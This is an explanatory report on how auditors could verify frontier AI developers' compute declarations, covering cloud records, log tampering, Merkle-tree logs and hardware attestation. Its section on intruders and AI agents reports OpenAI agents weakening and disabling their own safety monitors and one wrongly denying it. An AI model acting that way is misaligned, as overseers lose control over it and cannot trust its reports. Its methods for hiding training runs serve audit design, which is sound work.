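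According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of compute and has not explained how it allocates the cost to each use. If the same chips serve customers by day and generate reinforcement learning attempts at night, someone has to decide how to split the cost of their idle hours. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the annual accounts are audited but the 2026 results are not.

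Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives a similar total, $7.3 billion, from the filing. The similarity doesn't support Epoch AI's split between research and inference, because many other splits give the same total. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave more specific figures when they listed their shares in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's table, which draws on their listing documents, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

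Even an exact breakdown of spending by use would not show how compute was divided, because a dollar buys different amounts of compute at different times. According to Sacra, an investment research site, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly report that this was 77% more than in the second quarter, and that $5 billion of it went on short-term compute at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts. If the short-term price was double the long-term price, and Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by only about 32%. Spending would also overstate the share of compute used to serve customers if Anthropic used the more expensive chips mainly for them.

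Two identical chips doing identical work can also appear differently in the accounts, depending on the form of the contract. Anthropic records the cost of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, whether or not it uses the chips. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounting rules treat these leases more like investments. The filing also gives no percentages for Anthropic's four chip families, which differ in price and speed. It doesn't report how many tokens the models processed or how much of the contracted capacity is in use, so readers have no physical quantity they can use to convert the dollars into FLOP.

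### Splitting one run into several

A developer can also hide a large run by dividing it into pieces that are each too small to attract attention. For example, it could train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP on one company's cloud, save the weights, and continue with the same amount on each of two others. The total, 1.2 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold, but each provider has a record of only a third of it.

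*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares splitting a training run with splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit. A developer could run the pieces one after another, or at the same time in several accounts that exchange weight updates. It could also disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation or a service for customers.

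Their method relies on cloud providers' records. The provider first sorts each workload using three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed at which machines exchange data. A workload counts as training if it exceeds the limits for all three or if the customer declares it as training. If it exceeds only one or two, it is "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for total operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, so that the pieces of a split training run still exceed it.

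For each customer and period of time, a second algorithm adds up the possible training workloads that ran one after another, then those that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then both kinds together. The customer needs inspection if any sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist assume that slower training is harmless because the model would be out of date before it was finished.

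The paper concludes that detection is probably feasible, but it supports this with argument and not with experiments. Its best argument is that a developer who adds fake activity to disguise a training run doesn't reduce the arithmetic or communication that the training itself needs.

Seferis and Fist identify an exception, a training method in which the parts of a split training run exchange little data. Researchers have used it to train small models, with up to a billion parameters, across four sites with about 500 times less communication. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be conspicuous for a frontier model. The weights of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so exchanging them a million times would move 810 petabytes, or about 1.6 petabytes after a 500-fold cut. But a developer might train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately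 and combine them at the end, which would leave almost no traffic to find.

False alarms look like a bigger practical problem. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, so many large services for customers would count as "potentially training". About 1,100 H100s at peak speed could reach 10^26 operations in three years. At the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic favours, about 110 would be enough, and many ordinary companies could rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but that assumption is much safer at 10^26 than at 10^25. The method would produce a list of customers to inspect, and inspectors would still have to find out what each one was doing.

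The method also needs providers to verify customers' identities and share their records, which they only partly do today. If a developer rents through an affiliate under another name, the algorithm will calculate two separate totals unless somebody links the accounts. An auditor inside the developer can calculate the total more simply, by tracing the final model back through its checkpoints and adding up the compute used by the jobs that wrote them. This works because each piece of a run that continues an earlier one has to load the weights that the earlier piece saved.

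### Objections and replies

"Capabilities research" is arguably too vague a category to audit. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but reply that the exact line matters little as long as developers can't use non-capabilities compute to greatly improve their models. The auditor would then have to judge how much a project improved the models, which is no easier. *How to pace the US frontier* more practically proposes making developers publish the code and results of any work they want to count as safety research. Competitors could then use any capabilities research hidden in that work, and the auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published it. But developers would keep their best methods out of such projects, which could make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project would allow some redactions and start with only 5% of compute.

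Computing overhead is a weaker objection to keeping better logs than to using stronger forms of proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a customer confirm which model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that generating a proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7–10% to the GPU time spent processing prompts. The proof would show which model ran, but not whether the request came from a customer or served the developer's own research.

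The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, instead describes the technical tools as not ready for use. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the overview is about treaties between states that would each have an incentive to cheat. An auditor invited by the developer can read code, question staff and follow the links between jobs without waiting for new technology.

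Developers may also object that how they divide their compute is a commercial secret. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, since auditors could verify a confidential report. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, discuss a wider range of information about AI progress and consider the commercial and geopolitical risks of disclosure "manageable". They think rivals probably know most of the industry's general technical metrics already, and they would share some details only with the government. But they oppose laws forcing companies to publish such metrics. Publishing the percentage of compute used for research, updated every two weeks, would probably reveal little about a developer's methods, but competitors could infer from a sudden rise that a large training run had begun.

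Zero data retention is the hardest of these problems, because it removes the transcripts an auditor would read to find out what a request was for. A developer could generate synthetic data through an account with this protection, and the log would show only the account, the model, the chip-hours and the number of tokens. The auditor could check whether the customer exists and paid a normal price, which would expose a fake account but not a real company that sells the output back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customers' data. The auditor could then look for such data in the training jobs, whose code and datasets the developer has to log, without reading any customer's requests.

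## What changes when the developer runs the systems that keep the logs?

All these tests rely heavily on records that the developer's staff could change. Whether anyone outside the company would notice a change depends mainly on who owns and runs the chips.

### Three ways to host the chips

A developer can rent chips from a cloud company, take over a whole site that a partner runs for it, or run its own data centre. Contracts differ, but control is typically divided like this:

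| | Chips rented from a cloud company | Dedicated site run by a partner | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud company | Partner | Developer |
| Measuring software | Cloud company for billing, power and network traffic; often the developer for chip activity | Partner for power and faults; developer for jobs and chip activity | Developer |
| Log store | Each company keeps its own | Each keeps its own, but the developer has nearly all the detail about jobs | Developer |
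| Administrator accounts | Cloud company for the hardware; developer inside the rented machines | Partner for the building and hardware; developer for most of the software | Developer |
| Records a second party holds | Chips rented, hours, power and network traffic | Capacity supplied, power and repairs | Deliveries of chips and electricity, but nothing about jobs |

Cloud companies have the best outside records of chip-hours because they bill customers for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data. Customers can't edit the provider's power and network readings either, but they could make those readings misleading by changing how a job runs, which would probably slow it down. Some providers also record how heavily each chip is used. Providers normally don't look at customers'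 code, data or training settings, so they know much more about how long a customer used the chips than about what the customer used them for.

A customer who rents chips may still run the software that measures them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose readings from an Nvidia monitoring tool were open to anyone on the internet. Voltage Park, a cloud provider, had 71 of the exposed machines and confirmed that customers had installed the tool on all of them. An auditor who receives telemetry from the cloud should therefore ask who installed the software that produced it.

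At a dedicated site, the partner often charges for capacity, so the bill is the same whether the chips are training or idle. The contracted capacity still puts an upper limit on compute. A site with fewer than about 3,200 H100s could not reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, even if every chip ran constantly at its 16-bit peak. But a site with 50,000 could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and a limit that high is little help in checking the compute used for a single model.

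When a developer runs its own data centre, only the developer has a record of the jobs. Suppliers know how many chips they delivered and how much electricity the site used, but an auditor has to rely on the developer to report how much of either each model used.

A developer can use all three kinds of site for one model. Suppose it declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 6 × 10^25 was on rented chips and 3 × 10^25 in its own data centre. The cloud company's bills might confirm the rented part exactly, but the true total would still be above 10^26 FLOP if the developer left out just over a quarter of the work done in its own data centre. An auditor should ask for the split by site early on, and do most of the testing where no second party has records.

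### Management override

Controls restrict what employees can do, but the executives in charge of the controls can suspend them. Auditors call this management override. Suppose a company requires a second person to approve any change to the label of a finished job. The head of infrastructure could tell two engineers to relabel 4,000 training jobs as research, with one making the changes and the other approving them. Every change would have a request, an approval and the right dates, so an auditor who tested 45 of them would find no deviations.

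Financial auditors assume that this risk exists in every company, however good its controls look, and they test for it directly. They examine unusual manual entries near the end of the period, estimates that all lean in the same direction, and large transactions with no clear business reason. A compute auditor can similarly list every bulk edit made between the end of training and the declaration. If the utilisation figure, the excluded jobs and the conversion between chip types all lower the total, the pattern may be indefensible even if each choice is defensible on its own. It also helps to ask the engineers who ran a job what it was for, without their managers present.

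A criminal case from 2026 shows how far senior staff might go to mislead inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already left for China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A serial number is weak evidence if the people being inspected printed the label. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

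Auditors cannot yet rule out this kind of deception at an AI developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They consider that level infeasible for now.

### When one team can edit both logs

An auditor who finds that the scheduler's records match the telemetry will have more confidence in both, but how much more depends on who could have edited them.

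Suppose the two logs match for 95% of honest declarations, after the auditor has allowed for restarts and other innocent differences. If separate teams keep the logs and one of them falsifies its own, perhaps only 10% of false declarations would match. A match would then be 9.5 times as likely for an honest declaration as for a false one, which makes it good evidence of honesty. But if one team can edit both logs, it can make them agree, and about 95% of false declarations would match too. The auditor would then learn nothing from a match about whether anyone falsified the records. The comparison can still catch honest mistakes, because nobody edits the logs to hide them.

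To find out which case applies, the auditor can check the administrator lists from the earlier access tests for names that appear on both. Even if there are none, the same people may control both logs. For example, both logs might be stored in one database service, or one team might run the login system for the whole company and be able to give itself any access right.

Adding a third internal log doesn't help if the team that controls the first two also controls it. An auditor would learn more from one month of the compute provider's billing data, even though it is far less detailed, because the developer's staff can't change it.

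### Remedies for logs that the developer keeps

Telemetry is only as reliable as the program that collects it, which the developer's engineers can usually modify. An auditor can compare the installed program with the maker's original, but an altered system could also falsify the result. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype with a stronger check, which uses trusted platform modules, security chips found in most servers. When a server starts, the module records fingerprints of its firmware and main system files, and any change to these produces a different fingerprint. The prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the approved software measures the right thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses sensors outside the AI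 chips, which would estimate compute use without relying on the developer's software but would themselves need protection.

Research clusters tend to have many engineers with broad access rights, because a broken training run is expensive and someone must be able to fix it at night. Anyone with full rights over a server may be able to act under another person's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* (2026) describes intruders who gained such rights and then assumed ordinary users' identities without needing their passwords. The user name in a log entry may therefore be wrong even if nobody edited the entry. The usual remedy is to copy each record immediately to a store that the cluster's administrators can't change. The developer can also grant engineers full rights only for a few hours at a time, with a reason on file.

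Research code changes too fast for the approval process that suits metering code. If researchers edit a training program 200 times a day, a second person can't review every edit. Yet the same program may calculate the step times and utilisation that go into a compute figure. The developer can keep the count of chip-hours in the scheduler, where researchers can't edit it, and save the exact version of the code and settings with every job. An auditor who later questions a job can then work out how much arithmetic that version needed per token.

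A developer with several chip types and sites has more ways to lose track of a computing job. One site may record whole servers and another single chips, or two sites may use different names for the same model. Every site should export the same facts about each job, in the original units: the chip type, the number of chips, the start and end times, and a model identifier that is the same at every site. The developer can then convert everything to FLOP in one place, so an auditor has to check the method only once. The list of sites should come from leases and contracts, since a forgotten site won't be in the combined log.

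Developers who keep telemetry only briefly do so mostly out of habit, since it needs little storage. It is harder to keep evidence for an auditor the developer may not have appointed yet without handing over copies of everything. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the developer keep the original records for as long as necessary and give the verifier only commitments, short codes that fix the contents of a record without revealing them. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the developer enters them into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. A developer who had deleted or altered a chosen record could not produce one that matched its code.

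This design would also protect trade secrets, which ordinary job logs can reveal. A job's name might include the number of experts in a new model or a setting that took months to find. Replacing each name with a code hides these details and still lets the auditor count chip-hours, as long as every log uses the same code for the same job. But it also removes most of the evidence about what the job was for, so the auditor should choose a sample of coded jobs and read the original entries. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team see sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share directly. If the developer runs that AI, the auditor would need to compare a few summaries with the original material.

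### Intruders and AI agents

Two incidents reported in late 2026 show that a developer can lose control of its own monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that one had then wrongly denied it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring*. In November, the security company Elastic reported an intrusion in which GPU monitoring showed false readings.

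The two OpenAI agents interfered with safety monitors, but nothing in the reports suggests that they touched records of compute use. Still, an agent that can edit the code around a monitor can probably edit the code around a compute meter too. An auditor's list of privileged users should therefore include every agent that can change logging, along with the person responsible for it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. A developer could therefore end up with gaps in its logs that no employee wanted or knew about. The finding also suggests that an agent's account of its own work is poor evidence, so an auditor should look at the changes the agent made.

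The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has since changed its automated code review to block attempts to turn off monitoring, and it plans to stop tasks automatically if they don't meet its safety conditions. Developers could protect compute records in a similar way, by setting the scheduler to assign chips only to jobs with metering on. An agent or a careless engineer would then notice the problem within minutes, because the job wouldn't run.

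### Reports from cloud providers

If the developer's own logs are hard to trust, a regulator could ask the cloud company instead. Heim and colleagues compare the cloud company's role to that of banks, which have to identify their customers and keep records of what those customers do. They describe two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's compute. The simpler one applies the hardware method to the customer's bills and assumes a utilisation rate. The other uses measurements, such as readings from chip counters, network traffic or power use.

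Executive Order 14110, now revoked, called for American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. It didn't specify how anyone would check the figures that domestic developers had to report themselves.

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for a different purpose. The United States might one day allow foreign cloud companies to buy its chips only if they limit how much compute they sell to certain customers, and someone would have to check that they did. Under the proposal, the provider would:

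- collect its allocation logs and billing records for each customer
- calculate the FLOP, using a default utilisation if it has no measurement
- add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours billed
- report the totals twice a year to the US export control agency or an accredited auditor.

Such a report can answer some questions without any knowledge of the customer's work. Suppose a developer rented 10 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put a model above the EU threshold if it all went into one model. The report can't show whether it did. But even at the chip's 8-bit peak, 10 million hours give only 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so no model trained entirely in those rented hours can have reached 10^26.

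Providers could try to tell training apart from other workloads, but there is little evidence that they can do so reliably. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that recognised different kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Heim and colleagues also think that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

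The provider carries out every step of Avellar and Grunewald's procedure itself. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that companies could falsify the documents that most of their proposals rely on, and they rate these audits as only moderately effective because a sophisticated actor could evade them. They argue that the procedure is worthwhile because every extra check makes cheating more expensive.

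Provider reporting is not an independent check when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a provider's report on that training would be Google's own declaration. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, so that a company can't avoid them by claiming it has no customer. That closes a legal loophole, but the company would still be reporting on its own training.

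Close partners are a harder case. Ramzanali (2025) describes today's AI companies as entangled across chips, clouds and models, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* notes that the largest cloud companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the companies that rent from them. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both sides profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

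Even so, a partner's report is stronger evidence than an internal one, because compute bought from another company usually leaves payment records, while compute used within a single company need not. A cloud company that leaves a million chip-hours out of its report has usually still charged for them, so the money appears in its revenue and in the developer's costs. To hide the hours fully, both companies would also have to falsify their accounts or disguise the payment as something else.

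### Would staff or the law prevent a false declaration?

Sceptics of elaborate verification can argue that a big lie about compute would need too many people. Researchers know roughly how large their training run was. Others schedule it, repair the machines, pay for the power and prepare the declaration, and any of them could talk. If 50 people know that a figure is false and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does so is

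0.98^50 ≈ 36%.

After three years, the chance that nobody has spoken is about 5%, which is a strong argument against large conspiracies that last for years. If only five people know, however, the chance is 74%.

The number of people needed to make a false declaration depends on how the developer does it. Rewriting the logs of several clusters might well involve dozens. Deciding that a set of jobs counts as research might involve two or three, and they may sincerely believe it. The engineers who ran those jobs know what the jobs were for, but they may never see the declaration, especially if it goes only to a regulator. Publishing the figure, or just showing it to the staff who trained the model, would take little effort and would allow more people to spot a mistake. AI agents may reduce the number of people able to do so, if they take over work on the logs that once needed a whole team.

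Some AI company employees have spoken out, in an open letter discussed by Fist and colleagues, to call on governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI. But signing a letter about policy is much less risky than revealing an employer's confidential figures. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists whistleblower protection for AI staff among the measures that might win large majorities in the next US Congress, so there is still no federal law specifically for them. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer who maintains the scheduler. US securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could cover a false division of compute in a company's accounts, but a false total for one model might not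 matter to shareholders.

Legal liability has similar gaps. A false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, but a wrong compute figure doesn't clearly violate California's AI law. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged senior people, which should worry others who are tempted to do the same. But if the charges are true, an executive was willing to risk prison to deceive inspectors, and it took a criminal investigation to expose the scheme.

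Staff and the law probably make it hard to forge records on a large scale for years. They do much less to prevent a few favourable decisions about which jobs to count, because the people involved may not think they are doing anything wrong. An auditor can address this by having someone from each of the research, infrastructure and finance teams sign the list of excluded jobs. Anyone who wanted to hide a run there would then need help from all three teams or have to deceive two of them.

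## Can logs be made so that later changes show?

A developer can keep its logs so that an outsider can tell if anyone, including the developer's own administrators, has changed an old entry. Engineers call this a tamper-evident log. It doesn't prevent changes, but it needs no special hardware and costs very little.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns any data, from one word to a whole database, into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the data gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

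Suppose a scheduler writes four entries:

| Entry | Job | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Pretraining | 1,000 | 24 | 24,000 |
| E2 | Pretraining | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| E3 | Research | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| E4 | Pretraining | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. Here H is the hash function, and a plus sign joins two pieces of data end to end:

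```
h1 = H(E1)
h2 = H(h1 + E2)
h3 = H(h2 + E3)
h4 = H(h3 + E4)
```

An auditor copies down h4 and leaves. Months later, someone changes the hours in E2 from 20 to 2, which changes h2 and therefore h3 and h4. When the auditor returns and recalculates the chain from the four entries, the last hash no longer matches the copy. Whoever edited E2 could have recalculated the chain too, and the log would then look consistent to anyone without the earlier h4. A hash chain therefore gives little protection if its last hash never leaves the developer's systems.

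Checking one entry in a long chain means working through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

```
                top = H(g + h)
               /              \
      g = H(a + b)          h = H(c + d)
       /        \            /        \
 a = H(E1)  b = H(E2)  c = H(E3)  d = H(E4)
```

To prove that E2 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor E2 and two hashes, a and h. The auditor calculates b from E2, then g from a and b, then the top hash from g and h. If the result matches the top hash on file, E2 is unchanged, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries. If someone had altered E2, the developer would need false values of a and h that still led to the old top hash, and nobody knows how to find them.

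Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that a longer log still contains the old one. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new top hash is H(top + x), where top is the old top hash and x is the combined hash of the four new entries. The developer supplies x, and the auditor computes H(top + x) and checks that it matches the new top hash.

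Proofs can leak information if entries are short. The proof for E2 includes the hash of E1, and someone who knows the log's format could hash entries for plausible jobs until one produced that hash. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

### From intruders to dishonest operators

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the log of a machine that an intruder might take over. It combines a hash chain with a secret key. After each entry, the machine replaces the key with a hash of it and deletes the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday finds Tuesday's key but can't work out Monday's from it, and so can't forge Monday's entries. The intruder can still write anything from Tuesday on. A developer that wants false records can do the same from the first entry, because it controls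 the machine from the start.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the operator of the log might be dishonest, so their design requires the operator to keep proving to auditors that old entries are still there and that each version of the log extends the previous one. For a log of 80 million events, a proof from their tree-based log took 3 kilobytes, compared with perhaps 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. If 50,000 GPUs each sent a telemetry record every 30 seconds, they would produce about 1,670 records per second, so a single core could have kept up in 2009.

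Each point in the tree can also carry information about the entries below it. In a compute log, this could be their total chip-hours: 44,000 at g, 32,000 at h and 76,000 at the top. The top hash would then fix the total as well as the entries. Crosby and Wallach use the same technique to let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would suit a developer that can't keep detailed telemetry forever.

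Merkle trees are already used to log website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs where issuers record the certificates they issue, so that site owners can look for any they didn't request. Proving that entries have only been added to a log takes at most 21 hashes when the log has a million entries. A compute log could also use a Merkle tree, but its entries would be secret, so no outsider would be checking them for false or missing jobs.

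### Write-once storage, deposits and outside copies

A developer can keep its log on write-once storage, which accepts new records but no changes or deletions. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it, and that prevention takes a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Many commercial write-once products use ordinary disks and enforce the rule in software, so an administrator with full rights and access to the machines may be able to bypass it.

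Depositing the top hash with an outsider makes later changes detectable even if administrators can alter the log itself. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft standard (Mih, 2026), describes a log that stays with the developer while a small signed checkpoint goes to outside witnesses at fixed intervals. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries, a hash-based code for the whole log, and the same two items from the previous checkpoint. The witness checks that the log extends the version it last accepted, without seeing any entries. A missing checkpoint is a warning sign. A witness that only timestamps checkpoints would not notice a rewritten log, and one run by the developer does not count as a witness.

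Daily deposits for a 60-day run would total 60 hashes, or less than two kilobytes. Services to receive them are becoming more standardised. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proposed internet standard for services that register signed statements.

The developer can also send each entry, as it is written, to a log store that a separate party runs. This copy survives if the developer destroys its own, whereas a deposited hash only shows that something is missing. Telemetry takes up little space, so the bigger obstacle is secrecy. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, so a developer could store the whole log outside, encrypted, and later release the keys to the entries an auditor samples.

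Hash deposits are the best first step because they cost almost nothing and reveal almost nothing. They have to begin before training does, since an auditor who arrives later can't create a deposit with an earlier date.

### What a matching hash proves

Suppose a witness received a top hash on 1 June, and in December the developer produces an entry that passes the check against it. The entry existed on 1 June and has not changed since, but it could be much newer than the date written in it. If no earlier deposit covers an entry dated 3 March, someone could have written it on 31 May. Daily deposits shorten the time available for backdating to about a day.

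Once the witness has checked every checkpoint, the auditor also knows that nobody has removed or reordered entries that an earlier deposit covered. That still leaves three gaps:

| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The entry was false when the developer logged it | An engineer labels a pretraining job as research | Compare the entry with the job's code and telemetry |
| The work never reached the log | A cluster runs outside the scheduler | Start from a full list of chips and look for each one's work in the log |
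| The developer keeps two versions of the log | A regulator sees a small training run, while the financial auditor sees all the chip-hours | Publish the top hash, or have several witnesses compare theirs |

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different users different versions of a log, but their specification doesn't include a solution. Outside witnesses ensure that everyone sees the same log, according to transparency.dev, a site about tamper-evident logs, but they don't check whether its contents are legitimate.

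Even with these gaps, deposits make cheating harder because the developer has to do it earlier. Without them, a developer could wait until a run had finished, see that the total was 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and relabel a tenth of the work as research to get below the EU threshold. With daily deposits, it would have to mislabel each job within about a day, before it knew the final total. Corrections would go into the log as new entries, so relabelling 4,000 finished jobs would leave 4,000 dated corrections for the auditor to find. But a developer that plans the deception before training starts can still carry it out.

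### Measurements signed by the chip

If the developer's software records a false reading, a tamper-evident log preserves it. Chips could reduce this risk by signing their own measurements before that software can change them. This would be a form of hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of its own state or the software it runs. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

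*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how compute logs could be made so that later changes show. A meter in the chip would count clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip would sign the count. A count of cycles alone would give only an upper limit on FLOP, because it doesn't show the chip's utilisation.

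With a suitable meter, a certificate could record that one chip performed 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP in June, which is about what an H100 does in 30 days at 400 trillion operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP would require about 9,600 such certificates. If the developer withheld a tenth of them, the total would be a tenth too low, even though every remaining signature would be valid. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also want a way to verify which chips were connected during a run.

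*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. These processors would combine their measurements and certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total. They could also certify that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. This would help verify negative claims, which are hard to audit, but it would not cover chips outside the set.

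| Part | Current state |
|---|---|
| Signed reports on a machine's firmware and software | Available on many servers and some AI chips |
| Counters of chip activity | Available, but the developer's software usually reads and reports them |
| Activity counts that the chip signs itself | Proposed |
| A signed total for one model across thousands of chips | Proposed |

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that the protected mode on GPUs, which encrypts data in use and provides some verification, did not yet work for jobs that run on several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that special chips for verification could take six to ten years, though they argue for an alternative.

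Security researchers showed in 2026 that they could forge attestation reports on some AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued patches, but an auditor should still check which firmware a server was running when it signed a report, and should keep running other tests even when the signature is valid.

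### A prototype that records training runs

A training platform can also produce signed records without special chips, as long as people trust its operator. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype built at Ghent University. The prototype generates an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model and what came out.

For each run, the platform records:

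- the dataset and any starting model
- the settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes through the data
- the software environment and measurements of the resources used
- the finished model, its test results and the logs.

The platform hashes the files with SHA-256 and signs the record. Anyone with its public key can later check the signature and compare a file with its recorded hash. In the team's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

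Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds on a computer with one consumer graphics card, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Larger files take longer to hash, but the added time should remain small. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 14 minutes.

The prototype achieves this by preventing users from running their own code, which could falsify the record. Users can upload data, models and settings, but the platform supports only classification and regression, two basic prediction tasks, in the TensorFlow framework. A frontier developer could not work this way, because its researchers constantly change their training code.

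Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the platform as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a future version. Who runs the platform matters because trust in the record depends on the platform's own signature. If an AI developer ran it, the developer's administrators could change the program that writes the record or misuse the signing key. The record also contains no FLOP total, though an auditor could calculate one if the record described the model and settings in enough detail.

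### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a specified calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained a model in a certain way while keeping the weights and training data secret.

Proving a whole training run still takes far too much computing time. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a six-day run on 50,000 H100s would occupy the same chips for about 16 years.

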